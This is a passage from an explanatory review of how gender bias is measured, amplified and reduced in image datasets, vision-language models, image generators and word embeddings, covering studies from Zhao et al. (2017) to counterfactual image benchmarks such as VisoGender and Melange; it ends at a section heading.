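LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million images with accompanying web text, and developers have used it to train open versions of CLIP. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in every image that was still online. A detection program drew a box around each person, and the researchers discarded boxes too small to judge, leaving about 200 million. Three VLMs labelled a sample of the boxes for perceived gender. The researchers trained a classifier mainly on cases where all three agreed and ran it on the whole collection.

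About 42% of the boxes contained men and 35% contained women, and most of the rest were unclear. Two human annotators checked 648 images and found that the classifier never mistook a man for a woman or the reverse, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when they thought the person was too hidden to judge.

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues could compare the data with trained models. For a word such as "sailor", they took all images whose captions contained it, kept those showing only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured CLIP's bias on the same word with a variant of the WEAT effect size, which compares how close the word is to photographs of women and to photographs of men.

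For Stable Diffusion, they aimed for 100 usable pictures per word and measured the share showing women. They fitted a straight line from the bias in the data to the bias in each model and reported *R*², the fraction of the variation between words that the line explains. For the CLIP model they plot, *R*² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which photographs of men and women they used, and was highest with photographs from LAION-400M itself. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.1 and 1.4, it was 0.64 and 0.63, even though those models were trained on a larger LAION collection.

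Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the remaining 30 to 40% could come from indirect associations (a word picks up a gender from other words that often appear beside it), the way developers sample the data, or amplification by the model. Fitting a more complicated curve raised *R*² by only one to three percentage points. Some of the remainder must also be measurement error, since a classifier supplied the labels and 100 pictures give only a rough estimate of a model's preferences.

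An *R*² of 60 to 70% measures how well the skew in the data predicts the model's bias. It does not show that the data contributes 60 to 70% of the bias and the model adds the rest. If a model doubled every departure from an even split, 60% men would become 70%, and 70% would become 90%. The data would predict this model's bias perfectly, with an *R*² of 1, even though the model exaggerates every imbalance. Measuring exaggeration requires comparing the size of the skew in the training data with its size in the model's output.

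### Cooking and the first measure of amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) made that comparison in *Men Also Like Shopping*, using a task that combines language and vision. In the imSitu dataset, each photograph comes with a verb and with nouns for the roles in the scene, including the "agent", the person performing the action. They tested a conditional random field, which scores the verb and nouns together, so it can use the fact that spatulas go with cooking. It can use gender in the same way.

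Their bias score for an output *o* (such as "cooking") and a gender *g* is the share of the occurrences of *o* that involve *g*:

*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / [sum of *c*(*o*, *g*′) over all genders *g*′]

Here *c* counts how often *o* and *g* occur together. With two genders, a score above 0.5 means that *o* leans towards *g*. Amplification is the score in the model's predictions on new pictures minus the score in the training data, averaged over the outputs. Each output's score is calculated for the gender it leaned towards in the training data.

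Zhao and colleagues found that men were the agents in 33% of the cooking pictures used to train a model, but in only 16% of the model's predictions. The score for women, who were the agents in the rest, rose from 0.66 to 0.84, an amplification of 0.18. Cooking is an extreme case. The average amplification over 212 verbs was 0.050, and fewer than half of the verbs showed any. The researchers also tested a model that names objects and gender in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with captions, and found an average amplification of 0.036 over 66 objects. In both datasets, the verbs and objects with the most skewed training data showed the most amplification.

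Training a model for accuracy can make its predictions more skewed than its training data. Suppose a model can recognise that somebody in a picture is cooking but cannot make out the person. If "woman" is the right answer about two times in three, the model makes the fewest mistakes by predicting "woman" every time, even though about a third of the people cooking are men.

To counter this, Zhao and colleagues required men's share of the predictions for each verb to stay within 0.05 of its value in training. They called these rules corpus-level constraints and applied them to the whole test set at once, because a share can't be checked on a single picture. Their algorithm has the model label every picture, checks the share for each verb, and adds a penalty to the labels that push a share out of range. It repeats these steps with the new penalties up to 100 times.

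On the test pictures, average amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for verbs (a 40.5% reduction) and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects (47.5%). Accuracy fell by no more than 0.13 percentage points. For cooking, men's share rose only from 16% to 20%. The method aims only to match the imbalance in the data, so complete success would have brought that share back to 33%. The method also needs a large batch of pictures and a model that outputs a gender label for each person.

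### Leakage from balanced data

Many vision models never state anyone's gender, but their outputs may still depend on it. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure for such models called leakage, which is the accuracy with which a classifier, called an attacker, can guess gender from information that should not reveal it. The measure extends earlier research on text by Elazar and Goldberg, who tested whether a classifier could recover writers' demographic traits.

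One attacker sees only the correct labels for a picture, such as "knife" and "oven", and guesses whether the person in it is a man or a woman. Its accuracy is the dataset leakage, λ_D. A second attacker sees the model's outputs for the picture, and its accuracy is the model leakage, λ_M. A mediocre model also makes random mistakes, which hide gender. Wang and colleagues therefore corrupted the correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model, at accuracy *a*, before comparing the two:

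amplification = λ_M(*a*) − λ_D(*a*)

They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to recognise objects in COCO and actions in imSitu without predicting gender. They then repeated the training on smaller datasets in which each label occurred about equally often with men and with women. The table gives the attackers' accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Training data | From labels as accurate as the model | From model outputs | Amplification (points) |
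|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 |

Balancing made the labels almost useless for guessing gender, yet the gap between labels and outputs stayed the same. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features. Researchers can balance the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, but not everything else in a photograph. If children are unlabelled and often appear in cooking pictures, for example, the model may learn to treat them as a sign of cooking. Since children appear more often with women across the whole collection, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

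The two attackers received different kinds of input, which probably inflates the gap. The attacker on the data side received yes-or-no labels, while the attacker on the model side received the network's raw scores, which show how strongly it favoured each possible answer. Raw scores can carry more information than labels, including information about gender. The experiment is therefore good evidence that balancing labels does not stop a network from encoding gender, but weaker evidence about the size of the amplification.

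Their remedy also came from earlier work on adversarial training. A second network, the critic, tries to predict gender from the recognition model's internal representation. The main model learns to recognise objects while making the critic fail, by minimising

task error − λ × critic's error

where λ sets how much accuracy to trade for concealment. Applied to the last convolutional layer, this cut amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 points on COCO and from 20.47 to 6.63 on imSitu. F1, a score that combines missed labels and false ones, fell by 1.21 and 2.26 points. Blacking out everyone in the COCO pictures with a rectangle achieved less, at 5.29, and cost almost 12 points of F1, since it also hid the objects people were holding.

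Wang and colleagues also used their leakage measure to test the corpus-level constraints of 2017, which had nearly halved amplification in COCO by the original measure. By the leakage measure, amplification rose from 12.85 to 13.15. The constraints adjust how often each object appears with each gender, but an attacker can use any pattern in the outputs, including combinations of objects. A developer who used only one measure could misjudge whether the fix had worked.

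### Which way the error runs

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found more basic faults in the 2017 measure. Men are in about 71% of COCO's pictures of men or women, so most objects appear more often with men, even some that are associated with women. Men are in 56% of the oven pictures, for example, which the measure counts as a bias towards men. But 56% is below men's overall share, so ovens are associated with women. When the model predicted even fewer men with ovens, it strengthened that association, but the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

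The measure also does not distinguish between two errors. Men make up 70% of the people in the training pictures with keyboards, but 83% in the model's predictions. The model could be predicting keyboards too often in pictures of men, or predicting "man" too often in pictures with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men but "man" too often in pictures with keyboards, so the increase came from its gender predictions.

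Their replacement gives a separate number for each direction. For an object *T* and a gender *A*, with a hat marking the model's prediction, the differences are:

- gender to object: *P*(*T̂* | *A*) − *P*(*T* | *A*)
- object to gender: *P*(*Â* | *T*) − *P*(*A* | *T*)

The first compares how often the model reports a keyboard when the person is a man with how often a keyboard is really there. The second compares how often the model reports a man when there is a keyboard with how often the person really is a man. If *A* and *T* occur together less often than chance would predict, the sign flips, so a positive number always means the model has strengthened the existing association. The measure then averages over all pairs. Because it compares each pair with what chance would predict, ovens count as associated with women.

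Amplification can rise in one direction without rising in the other. When Wang and Russakovsky masked the people in COCO pictures, object-to-gender amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model had to guess gender from the surroundings. Gender-to-object amplification went from about zero to slightly below zero. They point out that developers can eliminate object-to-gender amplification by not having a model predict gender, which few applications need.

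Wang and Russakovsky also weakened the original evidence. The 2017 COCO model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, when the true share was 71.2%. When they changed the threshold for predicting "man" so that the overall shares matched, average amplification by the old measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The corpus-level constraints had reduced it only to 0.021. Most of the average amplification in COCO was therefore a general tendency to predict "man" too often, which adjusting one threshold could correct. Wang and Russakovsky did not repeat this check on imSitu, the source of the cooking example.

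Amplification scores are also unstable. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point barely changes its accuracy but can change its amplification considerably. Wang and Russakovsky surveyed 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 gave a fairness result without error bars.

### Amplification in captions

Measures based on counting words don't work well for captions. A word count treats "a woman is cooking" and "a woman is making dinner" as different activities, although they mean the same thing, and it counts "a man is not cooking" as cooking. In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) instead apply leakage to whole sentences, in a measure they call LIC.

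They first replace words such as "woman" and "he" with a neutral marker. A classifier then tries to guess the person's gender from the rest of the caption. Each correct guess scores the classifier's confidence in it, and each wrong guess scores zero. The average over the model's captions is LIC_M, the average over captions written by people is LIC_D, and

LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D

A positive result means the model's captions reveal more about gender than the human captions do. If captions revealed nothing about gender, the classifier would be right half the time with 50% confidence, and would score 25 out of 100.

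All nine captioning models that Hirota and colleagues tested had positive LIC scores in the main experiment, from 3.7 to 11.8. Equalizer, which was designed to reduce gender bias by making a captioning model base gender words on the person and not on the background, scored highest. It reduced the share of captions with the wrong gender from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8. Wang and Russakovsky had already noticed this pattern in individual captions. For one picture, the original model described a man at a market selling bananas, while Equalizer described a woman in a red dress holding an umbrella, which corrected the gender but added stereotyped details. Equalizer therefore made fewer errors in inferring gender from objects, but more in inferring objects from gender.

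The finding that every model amplifies bias is less secure than the finding about Equalizer. When Hirota and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of BERT to read the captions, Equalizer still scored highest, but the oldest model scored −0.8 and another scored 0.3. People also use more varied words than captioning models do, so LIC replaces any human word that the model never uses with a blank token. This makes the vocabularies match, but it can also remove clues to gender from the human captions and so make the model look more biased by comparison.

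*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) replaces such a word with its nearest equivalent if there is one, such as "seat" with "chair". Its measure, DBAC, also tests the two directions separately, hiding the gender words to test how gender affects the rest of a caption and the object words to test how objects affect gender. It then divides the difference between the scores for model and human captions by the sum of those scores, which keeps the result between −1 and 1.

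To check it, they chose human captions in which men and women appeared equally often with the same objects but with different verbs, such as "lay" and "sit" for people on beds. They steadily increased the verb imbalance from 30:20 to 45:5, so that someone could guess gender correctly from the verb alone 60%, 70%, 80% and then 90% of the time. DBAC's bias scores for the captions followed this closely, at 0.64, 0.73, 0.80 and 0.89, while LIC's were 0.65, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.72. Two measures that only count objects stayed at 0.50, detecting no bias. Nair and colleagues call DBAC the only reliable measure for captions, but this test doesn't establish that. Part of DBAC's formula treats the object word as the only relevant information in the sentence, and they acknowledge that it can misestimate amplification when other words carry bias too.

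### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate?

With text-to-image models, the argument is about which part of the training data to compare with the output. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 on 62 occupations. They generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. CLIP classified perceived gender in both sets. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training images, then

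amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those in the generated pictures, so the distance from an even split grew from 25 to 40 points, an increase of 15. The average increase over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for version 1.4.

However, nearly 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, which the prompts did not. Caption writers mentioned gender more often when it was unexpected for the job, specifying it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. A model learns what a "female mechanic" looks like from such captions, but the prompt contains only the word "mechanic". Among engineers whose captions did not mention gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures, so this comparison shows no amplification for engineers.

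Seshadri and colleagues then narrowed the comparison for every occupation. They left out captions with gender words, chose the captions worded most like the prompts, or did both.

| Training captions used for comparison | Version 1.4 (points) | Version 1.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those closest to the prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
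| Closest to the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Amplification was minimal when the training captions themselves served as prompts. The remaining 4.35 points also varied with the prompt's wording, from 1.11 for the prompt about a face to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" the same occupations.

Not everyone who cites the paper mentions the correction. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, define amplification as a shift away from the proportions in the training data. They illustrate it with the engineer figures but don't mention the captions. The example fits their definition, since women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images and only 10% of those the model generates. But Seshadri and colleagues explain better why this happens, which affects how to fix it. If the learning process had added the extra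 skew, developers would need to change how the model learns. If the model has accurately learned that "engineer" with no gender stated usually accompanies a picture of a man, changing the captions or the mix of images is a more promising place to start.

The same problem may affect the LAION-400M study. Girrbach and colleagues also counted every caption containing a word, including captions that state the person's gender, but prompted Stable Diffusion with the word alone. This mismatch could account for some of the variation that their linear fit leaves unexplained.

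### Is amplification measurable in text-only models?

Researchers can measure amplification in the same way for text only when a task has correct answers, as object recognition does. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of detecting bots on social media, where each account either is or isn't a bot. Most uses of a language model have no correct answers. Neither "he" nor "she" is the correct way to fill the blank in "[blank] is an engineer", so the researcher has to decide how often the model should produce each.

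They showed how much the result depends on the baseline by testing FitBERT, a 2019 tool that uses BERT to fill gaps in sentences. They kept its outputs fixed and changed only the baseline. Amplification from occupation to pronoun was 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against the proportions in English Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training data, and −0.125 against US labour statistics. A negative value means that the model understates gender differences relative to the baseline.

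The Wikipedia figure is the only one of the three that compares a model with something it learned from, as the image studies do. Its margin of error was 0.031, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The comparison may also have the fault that Seshadri and colleagues found in captions, since a sentence in an encyclopedia usually has more context than a test sentence with a gap. WEAT scores describe associations in the finished embeddings but do not compare them with the frequencies in the training text. The available results therefore do not show whether vision models amplify gender bias more than language models do.

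More recent work measures change between models rather than from the training data. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) connects an image generator to a VLM that describes pictures. A prompt such as "a person feeling happy" produces a picture, the VLM describes it in up to 60 words, and the description becomes the next prompt. The loop continues until successive descriptions are nearly identical. Over repeated exchanges, the people in the pictures tended to look younger, and in pictures of emotions they also tended to look more female. The starting point is the baseline, so the method does not require access to training data, and researchers could run a similar loop between two language models.

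## Can test pairs that differ only in gender be made from images as they are from sentences?

Measuring amplification usually requires access to the training data. Researchers can test a finished model without that data by using a counterfactual pair, two inputs that should differ only in the gender of the person described or shown. If nothing else differs and the model responds differently to the two, gender must be the cause. Changing one word in a sentence usually meets that condition, but it is much harder to change only a person's gender in an image.

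### Sentence pairs and ambiguous questions

In the sentence "The engineer promised the client that he would send the drawings," a program that works out whom pronouns refer to should link "he" to the engineer. The right answer stays the same if "he" becomes "she". If the program then switches to the client, only the change of pronoun can explain the mistake.

WinoBias and Winogender are 2018 datasets of sentences that each include an occupation, another person and a pronoun. *VisoGender* explains that both separate easy cases, where the pronoun matches the job's majority gender in US labour statistics, from hard cases, where it does not. A program that does much worse on the hard cases is relying on stereotypes.

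StereoSet keeps the person the same and changes the description. Each item has a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless version. For "My sister is very …", these might end in "gentle", "tough" and "square". The bias score is the share of items for which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical version than to the anti-stereotypical one, so 50% is ideal. The meaningless version is used to test whether the model can handle language at all. According to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), GPT-2 and many other language models consistently assigned higher probabilities to the stereotypical versions.

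The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether a model guesses when it should not. In one item, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The text doesn't reveal this, so the correct answer is "unknown". A companion question is which of them was the board chair. *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian adaptation, explains that a model is stereotyping if it makes the woman the secretary and the man the chair, but if it gives the same answer both times, it may simply favor that word. Other items include enough information to answer, which tests whether a stereotype can override the facts. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) reports that BBQ has 58,492 questions, covering nine attributes and two combinations of attributes.

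### The same tests with pictures

*VisoGender*, the image version of the pronoun tests, has 690 photographs covering 23 occupations. A professional appears alone in 230 of them and with a second person, such as a patient, in the other 460. The model chooses between captions such as "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient". The gender gap is the model's accuracy for professionals whom annotators perceived as men minus its accuracy for those perceived as women.

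The researchers tested six CLIP-type models and two captioning models, BLIP-2 and GIT, all from 2023 or earlier. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the eight, with the gap in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | One person | Two people of the same gender | A man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92 (−14) | 79 (−18) | 36 (−35) |
| BLIP-2 | 92 (−9) | 93 (+6) | 60 (+9) |
| GIT | 96 (−7) | 97 (−7) | 48 (−47) |

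CLIP did worse than guessing when the picture showed a man and a woman. Its average accuracy and gender gap work out to about 19% accuracy for male professionals and 54% for female ones, so it chose "her" for most male professionals pictured with a woman. It may have matched "her patient" to a female patient, which would be a mistake about grammar, not jobs. Sentence tests can also confuse language ability with bias, but here the model must work out who is who in the picture as well.

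In a second task, the six CLIP-type models searched a gender-balanced set of photographs for a neutral phrase such as "the doctor and their patient". Each model's top five contained more men than women on average, although the results varied widely between occupations. CLIP retrieved more men even though it was more accurate with women's pronouns.

*VisoGender* balances the number of men and women, but its photographs are not strict counterfactual pairs. The male doctor and the female doctor are different people in different rooms, and each occupation has only five single-person photographs per gender. The researchers also had to drop occupations for which they found too few pictures. For example, they could not find five suitable photographs of a female plumber with a male client, so the test probably omits some of the most strongly gendered jobs.

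VLStereoSet, the image version of StereoSet, avoids the need for matched photographs by having the model choose between captions for a single picture. Its 1,028 images come from Google searches, and *debiaSAE* (2024) describes each as having a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical caption. But unlike an unfinished sentence, a picture can make one of the captions true, so the result depends on how well the model recognises what is in the picture as well as on its bias.

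Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, also kept the photograph fixed. They asked VLMs whether it showed, for instance, a female nurse, and then whether it showed a male nurse. This rules out differences between pictures, but one of the two questions describes the person wrongly. A model should answer them differently, so a change in the answer is not in itself evidence of bias.

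Melange is a closer image counterpart to BBQ, which Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) built after earlier attempts such as SB-Bench. They used an image generator to make a scene and two people separately, then combined them into one picture. A picture might show a man and a woman in a meeting room, and the model has to answer whether the secretary is the person on the left, the person on the right or unknown. Melange has 12,640 scenarios about gender and six other attributes, with ten pictures for each scenario. When a scenario tests gender, the two people match in age group and race, and they always share a background.

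Rezaei and colleagues gave the same scenarios to 23 open models in words and in pictures. The models chose "unknown" for an average of 79% of the text questions but only 50% of the picture questions, and every model did worse with pictures. A model's text score was a poor guide to its picture score. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the highest text score, 96%, but scored only 54% with pictures. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the scores of larger models fell less, but InternVL3.5-38B had the largest fall of the 23 models, from 91% to 38%.

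When Rezaei and colleagues asked seven of the models directly, they identified gender correctly 99.7% of the time, so they had not simply failed to recognise the people. The models chose a person much more often with pictures than with text, but these guesses were somewhat less likely to follow a stereotype (73% with pictures, 85% with text).

These averages cover several attributes, not only gender. The answer choices also differ between the two tests, describing the two people in the text version but giving their positions in the picture version. And BBQ has been public since 2021, so models may have learned from its questions that "unknown" is often correct. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but a good BBQ score does not establish that a model will be equally careful with pictures.

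Rezaei and colleagues could not turn some of BBQ's gender questions into pictures. They left out those that compare transgender and cisgender people, because a sentence can state the difference in one word but no reliable visual cue shows it.

### Generating a man and a woman in the same scene

Image generators can come closer to a true pair by producing nearly identical pictures of a man and a woman. PAIRS, from *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024), is a small dataset of this kind. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) and *GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced much larger ones. All the models these papers tested date from 2024 or earlier.

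| Dataset | Size | Image generator | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRS | 200 images in 50 scenarios | Midjourney | Four open VLMs |
| SocialCounterfactuals | 170,832 images with captions, in 13,824 sets | Stable Diffusion | Six CLIP-type models |
| GenderBias-VL | 5,924 image pairs, used in 34,581 question pairs | Stable Diffusion XL and an image editor | 15 open VLMs, GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro |

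Each PAIRS scenario has four versions, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Twenty of the scenarios are workplaces where the person could have either of two jobs, such as a hospital where someone in scrubs might be a doctor or a nurse. Fraser and Kiritchenko asked each model to choose between the two jobs and scored the one that employs mostly men as 1, the one that employs mostly women as −1 and any other answer as 0. An unbiased model would have the same average score for pictures of men and women, whether it declined to answer or relied on another clue in the scene.

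All four models had significantly higher averages for men. They tended to call a man in a headset a system administrator and a woman in a headset a receptionist. The 120 answers for each gender come from only 40 pictures, each shown three times, so the overall result is more reliable than the results for particular jobs.

Howard and colleagues made their sets with a method called Prompt-to-Prompt. It makes the images in a set share some of the internal maps that link words in the prompt to parts of the picture, so that the layout stays similar when "male" becomes "female". They then used a neutral query, such as "a construction worker", to search the images for each occupation. Their measure, MaxSkew, finds the most over-represented group in the top *K* results:

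MaxSkew@*K* = the largest value, over all groups, of log(actual share / desired share)

If men should be half of the top 12 results but are nine of them, the skew is log(0.75 / 0.5), or about 0.41. All six models produced skewed results when the groups combined gender with race or physical characteristics. For "doctor", four of them strongly favoured men. CLIP retrieved slightly more women, though in *VisoGender* it had favoured men on average. CLIP's top 12 doctors included no Black women, which a count by gender alone would not have shown. Its average gender skew was nearly twice as large among pictures of Indian people as among pictures of Latino people.

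For GenderBias-VL, Xiao and colleagues generated a picture of, say, a male chief executive and told an editing model to "turn him into a female". A VLM then chose between two similar jobs, one that employs mostly men and one that employs mostly women, such as chief executive and executive secretary. In the main version of the test, the gender word in the question changed along with the picture. The bias for a job is the average change in the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

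bias(job) = average of [*P*(job | man) − *P*(job | woman)]

The bias for a pair of jobs is then

*B* = ½ × [bias(mostly male job) − bias(mostly female job)]

A positive *B* means that the model links the mostly male job more closely with men. The absolute value of *B* averaged about 3 percentage points across the 15 open models and three versions of the test, but the largest values were 37 points for dentist and dental hygienist and 34 for chief executive and executive secretary. Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro only on the ten worst pairs, where Gemini-Pro had nearly three times as much bias as GPT-4o.

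More accurate models also tended to be more biased. This pattern may partly reflect how the test works. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a low average bias of 1.85 points, but it was right only 52% of the time. Its accuracy changed by 96 points when the two answers swapped places, so it was choosing almost entirely by position. A model that ignores the picture also ignores the person's gender, so a low bias score can mean that the model cannot do the task.

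### What changes along with gender

The generator may change more than the hair, face and clothes that signal gender. It might make a female chief executive younger than the male one, or give her a brighter jacket, because women looked that way in its training pictures. If a VLM then calls her a secretary, the cause could be her gender, her age or her jacket.

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured how many visual cues correlate with gender in ordinary photographs. They removed different parts of the images and trained classifiers to tell pictures of men from pictures of women. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random pair of pictures, one of each gender, in the right order, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives the results for COCO.

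| What the classifier could use | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4 |
| The person, without the background | 92.7 |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8 |
| The background, with a rectangle hiding the person | 70.8 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 |
| Pose alone, with size and position made equal | 58.0 |
| The picture's average colour | 58.0 |

The last result comes from three numbers, the average amounts of red, green and blue. Meister and colleagues think average colour works because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are lighter-skinned and photographed up close. Men also tended to appear smaller and in action, and women larger and standing still. In OpenImages, another large collection, average colour gave 59.1% and the background 63.0%.

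These results come from photographs, not generated pairs, and Meister and colleagues do not claim that every such cue makes a model treat people unequally. But a model trained on pictures like these can learn to associate framing, pose and colour with gender, so if the images in a pair differ in any of these, the model may respond to that difference as well as to gender. Clothing colour seems to matter even when a picture doesn't show gender. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) found that changing it from blue to pink substantially weakened the male association inside VLMs.

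### Do the checks on generated pairs go far enough?

Fraser and Kiritchenko checked the PAIRS images by hand and accepted small differences that they thought would not affect how people interpret the scene. They acknowledge a model might still react to these differences, but argue that it would also be a problem if small changes increased its bias. This is a fair criticism of the model, but it does not show whether gender caused the different answers.

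Larger datasets depend on automatic filters. Howard and colleagues generated 5.4 million images and kept about 3% of them. They used CLIP to reject images that did not match their captions and sets in which it could not detect the intended attributes. In a sample of 100 sets that varied race and gender, the attribute filter raised the share of images that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%. For GenderBias-VL, Xiao and colleagues kept only pictures that showed exactly one person and that CLIP classified as the intended gender. For Melange, a VLM rejected pictures that were unrealistic or had hidden faces, and human annotators then checked the rest.

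These checks establish that a picture shows a recognisable man or woman in roughly the right role, but they are much weaker evidence that two pictures differ only in gender. For example, Howard and colleagues required images in the same set to have a cosine similarity above 0.2, where identical images score 1.

Selecting for recognisable gender may make the problem worse. The women CLIP identifies most easily are probably those with conventional signs of femininity, such as long hair and make-up, so filtering with CLIP would favour stereotypical appearances. CLIP was also one of the six models that Howard and colleagues tested, and it had some of the lowest skew. Its ranking against the other models may be less reliable because it helped select the test images.

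Melange's ten pictures per scenario help to average out chance differences, such as an odd expression in one picture, but not differences the generator produces consistently, such as women smiling more than men. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for facial expression or clothing colour.

Agreement with employment statistics also doesn't show whether the measured bias comes from the models or from the pictures. In GenderBias-VL, the models' bias for each occupation had an average correlation of 0.68 with the gender balance of the US workforce. Random flaws in the pictures probably wouldn't produce this pattern, but an image generator that had learned the same stereotypes could.

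For a stricter check, researchers could adapt Meister and colleagues' method by hiding the people in a set of generated pairs and training a classifier to predict their gender from the rest of the picture. None of the filters described above does this. If the classifier did no better than chance, the backgrounds would probably be safe to use. Even then, the pairs would still differ in hair, face and clothing, and removing all of those differences would also remove the signs of gender that the test needs. An image pair therefore measures how a model responds to someone who looks like a conventional man or woman, while a pronoun swap can test its response to gender without specifying an appearance.

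## Can gender be removed from image representations as it was from word vectors?

A pair of inputs that differ only in gender can help repair a model as well as test it. "He" and "she" mean nearly the same thing apart from gender, so subtracting one embedding from the other should leave mainly gender. If gender lies along a single direction, a developer can remove that direction from the embedding of every word that ought to be neutral. Many attempts to debias CLIP (reduce its measured bias) apply the same idea to photographs without retraining the model.

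### Subtracting a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) introduced this method for words in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* and called it hard debiasing. They used 300-dimensional Word2Vec embeddings trained on Google News, each scaled to length 1.

Their first step was to find the gender direction. One pair of words is unreliable, because "man" can also be a verb or an exclamation. They therefore took the differences between ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and used principal component analysis to find the direction that the differences had most in common. This single direction explained most of the variation. It is written *g* and has length 1.

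The second step, neutralising, removes that direction from each word *v* that should be neutral:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *g*) *g*

The product *v* · *g* measures how far the word points along *g*. The method then rescales the resulting vector to length 1. It exempts words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". The third step, equalising, places the two words of each gendered pair symmetrically on either side of the neutral words.

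An invented example in two dimensions shows why both steps are necessary. Let *g* be (1, 0), with positive values meaning female, and let "nurse" be (0.6, 0.8), "woman" (0.8, 0.6) and "man" (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity of "nurse" is 0.96 with "woman" and 0.28 with "man". Neutralising subtracts (0.6, 0) from "nurse", which leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after rescaling. But "nurse" is now closer to "man" (0.8) than to "woman" (0.6), because "man" has a larger second coordinate. Equalising gives "man" and "woman" the average of their second coordinates, 0.7, and opposite first coordinates, so they become about (−0.71, 0.7) and (0.71, 0.7). "Nurse" then has a similarity of 0.7 with each.

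Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly measured bias as the average size of the cosine between *g* and each neutral word. Their method can't fail on this measure, because neutralising sets all of these cosines to zero. They knew that the measure misses what they called indirect bias. For example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball", based on how much of the similarity disappeared when they removed *g*. After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations furthest towards "softball", but "bookkeeper" still was.

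### The bias that remained between words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much of this indirect bias survives hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe whose training concentrates gender in one coordinate that users can then drop. In one test, an algorithm sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias into two clusters without gender labels. In the other, a classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted whether 4,000 others had originally leaned male or female. Guessing would score about 50% in both tests.

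| Test (accuracy in percent) | Word2Vec | After hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original bias | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classifier predicts the original bias | 98.25 | 88.88 | 98.65 | 96.53 |

Removing one direction out of 300 barely changes how similar most words are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "woman" than to "man", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT tests with men's and women's names on the hard-debiased embeddings, and all three associations were still significant, though the one for science and the arts only barely (*p* = 0.047).

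Not all of the remaining clustering is evidence of stereotypes. The most biased words include "rookie" and "training camp" on the male side and "bra" and "breastfeeding" on the female side. Words about sport would be close together even if nobody associated sport with men. The clustering still poses a practical risk, because a program that screens job applications could learn to prefer some male-associated words and extend that preference to their neighbours without processing the word "he".

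### Removing everything a linear classifier can use

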